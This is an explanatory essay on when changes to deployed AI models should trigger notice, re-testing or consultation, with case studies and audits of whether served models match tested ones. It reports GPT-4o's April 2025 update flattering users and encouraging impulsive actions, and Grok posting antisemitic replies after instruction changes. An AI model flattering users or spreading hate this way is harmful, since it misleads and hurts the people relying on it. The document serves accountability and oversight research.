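# When a Model Update Should Count as a Material Change Requiring Notice and Review

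## What an update can change and what a notice rule must settle

Companies keep changing AI models after release. They retrain a model, rewrite the instructions it receives, adjust the filters around it or shorten the time it spends on a question, often without renaming the product. Many of these changes are trivial, but some alter answers that people and businesses depend on. A *material change* is one important enough to trigger a duty under a rule, such as notifying someone or repeating a safety test. Medical device regulators and labour contract negotiators have long argued about which changes count as material, but the argument is much newer for AI models.

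In January 2026, users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, could choose Light, Standard or Extended to set how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, worked on a question. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened Light and Standard after observing that users preferred faster responses, and it shortened Extended by mistake. Users who chose Extended then got less reasoning from a model with the same name at the same setting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later. The entry explaining the mistake has the same date, and nothing in it indicates that OpenAI had changed the model itself.

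### The layers of a deployed system

Users receive the output of a stack of components. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to that stack into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people use it.

The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A provider can retrain the weights on new data, distil a large model (train a smaller one to imitate it), or quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision to save memory and money). Changes to the weights can affect any answer, and their effects are hard to foresee. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites work in which reordering the training data was enough to produce a substantially different model.

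The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt, a text that the provider places ahead of the user's message. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, so a stricter classifier can turn an answer into a refusal. Retrieval fetches documents for the model to draw on, and a change in what it fetches changes the facts in the answer. Providers can also remove tools. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models. A router decides which model handles a message. Until October 2025 OpenAI's router sent conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, but after an update it sent them to GPT-5 Instant. A person in distress could therefore get an answer from a different model than the week before without having chosen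 either. The reasoning budget, which OpenAI cut in January, is also part of this layer.

The surface is either the chatbot or the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change in the API. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT a month later, users who returned to existing conversations continued them with newer models.

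Some changes are hard to classify. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can process. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but it said no action was required for a smaller fix of the same kind to GPT-5.4 in March. An image encoder can be considered part of the model or part of the system, but a business that sorts photographs of damaged goods would see the difference either way.

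So the layer where a change is made is a poor guide to how much it matters. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster in the API and said the weights were the same. Such a change takes a lot of engineering but need not alter any answers. The mistake with Extended was a much smaller change, yet it degraded answers for the users who had asked for more care. Abraham and Bucknall observe that most governance duties apply to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system.

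### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Developers who want stable behaviour rely mainly on the model name they put in each request. A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) gives the example of `gpt-4.1`, an alias for the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. Google Cloud also maintains aliases that automatically switch to the latest stable Gemini model.

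The alias `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and logged updates to newer versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI's documentation for *chat-latest* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" but lists no dated snapshot under that name, so a developer who calls the alias cannot keep it on one version.

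A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not everything that affects its behaviour. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits to keeping the weights behind a model identifier constant for as long as the identifier is available. It adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. The identifiers are also easy to misread, because `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, in the same format, is a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall list `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage but describe its whole generation as fixed in another.

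A date in a model's name does not guarantee a fixed version. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to a newer model dated 05-06. In an open letter on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer complained that Google had not announced the change and that a dated name implies a fixed version. Another developer reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Others in the thread replied that Google had labelled the model a preview and had promised nothing. One participant would have preferred an outage, because developers notice an outage at once but can spend hours debugging an app that merely behaves differently.

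Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* roughly as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and is made without public disclosure. When scoring providers, they also require the disclosure to tie the change to a named version and an effective date. OpenAI announced and dated each move of `chat-latest` to a new version, but the entries neither name that version nor describe how its behaviour differs. These updates therefore look silent under the stricter definition, though they are arguably public under the looser one.

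### Update opacity

A user who knows that an update has happened may still be unable to make sense of it. Hatherley calls this *update opacity*, meaning that experts cannot tell by inspection why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In the example, a doctor enters three findings into a diagnostic system, receives a diagnosis and acts on it. After the developer updates the system, the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, who resembles the first in every relevant respect, and receives a different diagnosis. The newer version may be better on average and still be wrong about this patient, and the doctor cannot examine the reasoning of either version.

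The more familiar black-box problem concerns a single version of a model. Tools built for it, such as overlays that show which part of a scan most influenced the output, explain the current version's output but don't compare it with the previous version's.

The practical harm runs through habit. People who work with a system learn when to trust it and when to overrule it. Hatherley reports a finding by Bansal and colleagues from 2019 that updates upset this learned picture and that the joint performance of human and machine drops sharply until the user has relearned it. The same researchers proposed a compatibility score C for an update:

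C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 test cases and the new one in 85, including 72 of the 80 that the old version got right. C is then 72/80, or 0.9. Accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but eight answers that an experienced user had good reason to trust are now wrong. A provider that tests only overall accuracy would correctly report an improvement, but the new errors would still surprise the user.

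Hatherley gives three reasons to treat updates to a machine-learning system differently from changes of mind by human experts, who often tell no one and aren't expected to give notice: a colleague can explain the change when asked, a small piece of new information seldom overturns an expert's judgement, and a machine-learning system can affect millions of decisions at once. The third reason seems the strongest. The first is weaker for chatbots, because they also readily give explanations, though these may not be the real ones.

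Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat the problem as one of access over time. The relevant information may not exist because nobody logged the change, or it may be in technical files that the user never sees. Even a user who has the information may be unable to use it, like a clinician in acute care with no time to read release documentation. Publishing it therefore helps only some users. Hatherley considers "update cards", short statements after each update of what has changed in the model's performance, data and known biases. He finds them useful but limited, because they describe the model in general and the doctor wants to know about one patient.

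### Three duties and who is owed them

A *trigger* is the condition that, once met, brings a duty into force. For AI updates there are three candidate duties.

*Re-evaluation* means repeating some or all of the safety and capability tests after a change. The provider owes this to the public, which bears the risk, and to regulators and customers, who read published test results as a description of the product they are getting and mostly will never look at the raw results.

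*Disclosure*, or notice, means telling affected people or an authority about the change, before or after it happens. The people with the best claim to notice are those who must do something differently because of the change, such as a developer who has to rerun tests or a clinician who should stop relying on some kinds of output.

*Consultation* means hearing from affected people or their representatives while the change can still be altered. It matters most to people who cannot easily switch to another supplier, such as employees whose employer adopts the system.

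There is no reason for one threshold to govern all three. A more casual tone hardly warrants new tests of dangerous capabilities, but a company that runs a bereavement helpline on the model would want to know about it. A jump in a model's skill at finding security holes warrants retesting even if ordinary users notice nothing. An employer may also hand half of a clerk's work to a well-tested model that nobody has altered in months, which is a strong reason for consultation but no reason to retest. A full evaluation also takes much more work than a log entry. Abraham and Bucknall accordingly propose separate triggers for re-evaluation, updated documentation and logged disclosure, but none for consultation.

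### How low the threshold should be

The argument for a low threshold starts from people's reliance on a model's existing behavior. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay that draws on research by the Future Society, a nonprofit, describes a hypothetical health startup that builds a mental-health assistant on another company's model. After a seemingly routine update, the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance, and the startup withdraws it. OpenAI had just rolled back a real GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. After the Gemini redirect, a forum thread titled *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* described similar harm to a real app, though the app's makers are the only source for that account.

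A second reason is safety, because a provider's intentions for an update are weak evidence of its effects. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a snapshot of its o4-mini model meant only to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A rule exempting changes that providers regarded as cosmetic would have exempted this update from scrutiny.

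Unannounced changes also weaken accountability. Regulators and customers use published evaluations as evidence about a system, but that evidence no longer holds if the provider has since changed the system without saying so. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine providers and found no public way to confirm that the system in use is the one that was evaluated.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would disrupt their work and make the few changes that matter easy to miss, so they would disclose only changes that pass set thresholds. They also reject telling users nothing, because that undermines justified reliance, and freezing updates, because a frozen model loses accuracy as the world diverges from its training data. For example, a diagnostic model can become less accurate when a hospital changes its record software, even if nobody changes the model.

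Delay is a more serious drawback. A provider that finds a way around its safety filters wants to close it the same day, and advance notice might help attackers find it. Ordinary improvements would also arrive later. The Future Society's researchers found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at first release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. Providers would also face higher compliance costs and more exposure to audits, which Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist.

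These objections do not apply equally to the three duties. Overload is a reason not to message every user, but it is a weak objection to a public log that people consult when something looks wrong. The worry about security fixes is a reason not to require notice or review *before* a change, but a provider can still patch first and report afterwards. An exemption for safety fixes might also be fairly narrow. Of 143 updates from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025, the Future Society's researchers classed 4.8% as mainly concerned with safety and security, and 61.1% as capable of raising systemic risk, although changelogs probably omit many quiet patches. On balance, a low threshold looks well justified for logged disclosure but much less so for full re-evaluation.

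### Seven questions for any trigger rule

Labour contracts, product-safety law and AI statutes word their tests differently, but their drafters all face the same choices.

1. What kind of change counts? A rule confined to weights would have missed the cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time. A rule that reaches every component would also catch a speed-up that alters no answers.
2. How large must the change be? Drafters can measure size in benchmark points, in the share of answers that differ, in lost compliance with a legal standard or in jobs affected.
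3. Large for whom? The image bug in GPT-6 Sol mattered a good deal to customers who sent pictures and not at all to the rest. An average over all users would have made it look small.
4. Against which baseline, meaning the earlier version that serves for comparison? If each new model behind `chat-latest` need only resemble the one before it, a series of small steps can add up to a large change that never meets the threshold. Comparison with the last version that went through full testing would catch it.
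5. Who decides whether the threshold has been met? At present it is usually the provider, which told customers to rerun their tests after one image fix and to do nothing after another. A regulator, an arbitrator or an outside tester could decide instead.
6. When is notice due? For retirements, providers already commit themselves well ahead: Digital Matters, checking in October 2026, found that OpenAI promised six months for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Google promised two weeks' warning by email before a breaking change behind an alias. OpenAI's explanation of the Extended cut came after the fact.
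7. What follows a breach? Fines and damages are the usual answers, but software allows another, which is to put the old version back. The developers who protested against the Gemini redirect asked for exactly that. It works only if the provider has kept the old version and can still afford to run it.

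## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other changes made under an unchanged name

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model so sycophantic, meaning prone to telling users what they want to hear, that OpenAI withdrew it within days and restored an earlier version it had kept. OpenAI then published two accounts of the failure, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

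### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on a large body of text into a usable assistant. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

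The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable.

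OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'. They seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, they were also more likely to come back daily.
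- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team behind the vibe check had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review. Overriding the testers would be harder to excuse if staff had already named the problem than if they had felt only a vague unease. Either way, the process did not set how much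 weight the testers' doubts should carry against good metrics, and OpenAI released the update.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when OpenAI published a release note about when the model saves memories and how well it solves science and engineering problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users could learn from these announcements that GPT-4o had changed, but not that it would flatter them more, a tendency OpenAI had not measured.

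ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and complaints came at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

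OpenAI restored a version from late March that was also too sycophantic. Altman acknowledged the problem in "the last couple of" updates, which included that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases can't be attributed to an update that lasted a few days, and the March version, which drew far less attention, may have mattered more. A test that compared April's model only with March's would have used a baseline that was already too flattering.

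### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, including "subtle" ones, and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates. On 12 May 2025 it logged a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions about generating images. In March 2026 it logged an update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

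In other cases, OpenAI did not log changes when it made them. The June 2025 o4-mini snapshot first appeared in the release notes when OpenAI withdrew it, only five weeks after the promise. OpenAI logged the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time only when it reversed one of them. In the same entry, it disclosed another small cut made the day before.

In September 2025, paying users complained that ChatGPT was switching them to other models mid-conversation. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the switches "silent overrides". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that OpenAI had described the router earlier that month as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category. ChatGPT would identify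 the active model only if the user asked.

OpenAI has done worse at disclosing known limitations. It listed some for a voice upgrade in June 2025, including odd variations in pitch, but none for the 2026 updates to the style of its Instant models. Altman described the February update as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 to reduce flattering language for free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who had not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* specifies who got the update but not how flattering the model had been.

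Outsiders have little way to check the promise to block launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 under a new number in December 2025, it published an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety testing. But its release notes for the two updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in early 2026 give no test results. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley circulated a memo in October 2025 that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which the sycophantic update had done well.

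### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had its best-known failures with instructions rather than training. Its chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the line, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could find it because xAI left the prompt open to inspection.

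At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X without authorisation. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock. It did not identify the person or give the wording of the change.

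In July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok before and after xAI's updates. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July.

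xAI said the other change was an accident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July it updated code that fed into the X bot, and the update added a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, as PolitiFact recounts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible and identified three, which Willison (2025) quotes. They encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and keep its replies engaging, so it joined in when a thread already contained hate speech.

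xAI's explanation is plausible, but its deliberate edit a few days earlier had pushed Grok in a similar direction, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. Publishing the prompt, the remedy from May, was little help because the old instructions came in through other code. xAI also said that it tests each new model by itself and then inside the bot. The July update involved no new model, so it is unclear whether any of those tests ran. US lawmakers asked xAI what testing it completes before deploying updates to Grok, in a *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) released by Senator Hickenlooper's office.

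### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Anthropic unintentionally changed how Claude behaved in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company traced a run of poor answers to faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because, after one request was misrouted, their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Among requests made through Amazon, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%.

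A rule with a threshold of 1% of requests would thus have missed this fault for more than three weeks and would never have applied to Amazon's customers. The result would have been very different under a rule based on the number of affected users.

The other two faults came from updates on 25 and 26 August. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed a bug that could discard the most probable word. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding that bug, and Anthropic removed the fix because it believed it had solved the underlying problem.

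Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

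### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Developers who called the models directly through the API saw no change.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. OpenAI had made much the same trade-off in January, but Anthropic told users about its change in a message inside the product. After users complained, Anthropic added more notices and made the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium, so notice evidently did little for people who leave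 settings alone. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save users money. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

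On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, staff ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

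Since then, Anthropic has committed to running a broad set of tests, for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less intelligent. The testing commitment sets almost no threshold for re-evaluation, but Anthropic made it voluntarily and can drop it.

### What different triggers would have caught

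A rule could require review when a provider uses a given amount of computing power on training, when a capability score changes, when a model does badly on a behaviour test, or when a log records a change to a component. The table gives a judgement on whether each trigger would have flagged these changes before release.

| Change | Training compute | Capability score | Behaviour test | Component log |
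|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Probably not | No, scores looked good | Yes, if it measured sycophancy | Yes, if it covered reward signals |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | No | No | Yes, unless the employee bypassed it | Yes, if automatic |
| Grok, 7 July 2025 | No | No | Yes, if run on the whole bot in hostile threads | Yes, if it covered code as well as prompts |
| Claude faults, August 2025 | No | Not with the benchmarks in use | Unlikely for faults this intermittent | Yes, among many routine entries |
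| Claude Code effort setting, March 2026 | No | Yes, if a slight drop counted | Unlikely | Yes |
| Claude Code memory bug, March 2026 | No | No | Yes, if it resumed idle sessions | Yes |
| Claude Code prompt line, April 2026 | No | Yes, with the wider tests | Only if it checked for overly short answers | Yes |

Training compute is the worst measure for identifying these changes. Only the GPT-4o update involved training, and that post-training probably used little compute compared with building the model. Capability scores are somewhat better, but they don't detect flattery or hate speech, because a very capable model can produce both.

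A behaviour test is the most direct check, but only for behaviours that someone thought to test. A change log also records changes whose effects nobody foresaw, but it doesn't show which changes matter. Anthropic's engineers knew that they had changed the traffic system on 29 August, and complaints jumped the same day, yet they did not immediately connect the two. It therefore seems better to use the log to decide when to run tests, and the test results to decide whether users need notice.

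### Deliberate, unauthorised and accidental changes

A provider can give advance notice only of changes it knows about, such as the new default in Claude Code and xAI's deliberate edit in July. xAI could not have given notice of the 14 May edit, which it had not authorised. Controlling who can change the prompt is the better protection against such edits. Anthropic also could not have announced faults it had not yet discovered.

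Many of these changes were partly deliberate and partly accidental. OpenAI meant to update GPT-4o but not to make it sycophantic. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning, but only once. The infrastructure faults of 2025 came largely from updates that engineers had released on purpose. Whether a change counts as an accident also depends on what the company knew and intended, which outsiders usually learn only from the company. A rule that exempted accidents would give providers a reason to call their mistakes accidents, and xAI's two changes in July show how hard it would be to dispute such a claim.

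One rule could still cover all three kinds of change if it depended on the effect on users and set different deadlines. Providers would give notice of a planned change before release, and of any other change within a fixed period after learning of it. It is hard to decide when a provider has learned of a fault. Anthropic received complaints in early August, opened an investigation in late August and announced the causes on 12 September. A deadline that ran from the first complaints would produce many false alarms, while one that ran from a confirmed cause would give providers a reason to investigate slowly. Running it from the start of an investigation is probably the best compromise, although a company could then put off opening one. The first notice would also have to be provisional, telling users that answers may be worse than usual before the cause is known.

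## Audits of whether the model being served is the model that was tested

Most of what outsiders know about the faults of 2025 and 2026 comes from the companies responsible for them. To check these companies' accounts independently, an auditor needs to know which version the provider tested, which version it now serves, and whether the two are the same. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the tested and served versions the chain of custody, after the records that track evidence in a criminal case, and they found it incomplete at all nine developers they checked.

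### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about what a provider discloses, such as whether customers can stay on a fixed version and whether safety reports identify the version tested. Four more questions apply to the study's seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models. One rater answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 items of evidence. The co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

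The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study. Cohere scored 22, a slightly higher percentage of its available points than OpenAI earned, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The counts for individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider makes public | Providers |
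|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix a version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on how behaviour changed between versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report naming the exact version tested, which customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to a safety report | 0 of 9 |

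The paper's figure for notes on behaviour is four in one sentence but three in the score beside it, and its tables do not show which is right.

Seven of the nine providers publish safety results. The main problem is that readers can't tell which system those results describe. Anthropic is the only provider that names the version it tested, and even its results only partly match the released model. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest figures is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it does not measure the product that customers use.

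A zero in the table means that Abraham and Bucknall searched public material for a counterexample and found none. It is not evidence that a provider swapped anything.

### Following the chain for deepseek-chat and GPT-5

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Over 19 months, its release notes recorded ten releases behind that name. With one of them, DeepSeek-V2.5, the company upgraded the model behind both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` but kept the names so that customers' software would keep working. DeepSeek announced these changes, but a company that tested `deepseek-chat` in mid-2024 and did not follow the release notes would soon have been relying on test results for a model it no longer used.

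Even an auditor who reads everything OpenAI has published on GPT-5 cannot match its safety scores to a specific snapshot or usage policy revision. The system card, about forty pages long, gives scores by category for several variants, which it calls `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The auditor can call dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` through the API, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so the auditor also cannot tell which revision was in force during the tests.

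OpenAI could fix the first of these problems by adding a line to the card. Verifying which model is being served is harder, because the model name in an API response is only the provider's statement.

A customer may also get different behaviour from the same named model after changing only the host. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, but the other six hosts do not.

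### Replicate's content hashes

Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a string of characters computed from the model's files. Changing even one bit of the files produces a different hash. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results and use it later to call the same version, because Replicate keeps old versions available.

Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that binding a name to a fixed version is feasible, and they seem right. A hash does not reveal the weights, so secrecy is a poor reason for a closed developer to refuse to publish one. But customers still have to trust that the host runs the files whose hash it reports. A hash of the weights, like a snapshot, also doesn't cover the system prompt and filters, which can still change. A hash that covered those too would change often and, like a change log, would not show which changes mattered.

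*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can give outsiders signed proof of the software running inside them. Running a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia H100 chip reduced the text produced per second by about 15% for a single request but by under 3% for 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The provider must also agree to set the system up, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

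### The ICML audit

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches much the same conclusion from a sample of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its full chain-of-custody test, which required providers to name the version that was evaluated, make a version identifier visible through the API, and state which behavioural changes lead to new tests or narrow earlier safety claims.

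The paper also reports four probes of live systems. One examined answers that redirect a user for safety reasons without refusing. The others compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3 (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address), languages within one deployment, and answers over 30 days at settings meant to keep them constant. Behaviour varied in all four, but the probes could not identify the cause. For example, a difference between two endpoints might come from the weights, a filter or the serving software.

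The ICML paper may be an earlier version of the Scorecard study, since both use the idea of a chain of custody and concern silent updates. But the samples differ, the Scorecard has no counterpart to the probes, and Abraham and Bucknall do not cite the ICML paper. The connection is unproven, but it would still be unwise to count the two as independent confirmations of each other.

### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

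A provider's terms may forbid outsiders from testing its model. Cohere prohibits use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall count all six as restricting benchmarking, but a stricter reading of the broader clauses would leave only Cohere.

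Anthropic enforced one of the broader clauses in July 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Customers tend to get either a provider's documents or the freedom to check them. The three providers without such restrictions, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored below average on disclosure, while Cohere discloses a good deal and has the most explicit ban.

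A notice rule that relied on outside tests would have to override these terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, perhaps on the condition that testers publish their methods and notify the provider.

### Comparing two batches of answers

An auditor who cannot rely on a provider's version labels can compare the model's answers over time, or compare them with answers from a trusted copy. Language models generate text partly at random, so two batches of answers from the same version will also differ. A two-sample test checks whether the batches differ by more than chance would explain.

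Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for text. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token, meaning a word or part of one, and use that count as a measure of similarity. They then calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

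If both batches come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate the result after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ. That 5% is the significance level, the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts. The test's power is its chance of catching a real difference.

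With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) from text unrelated to the training data. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages.

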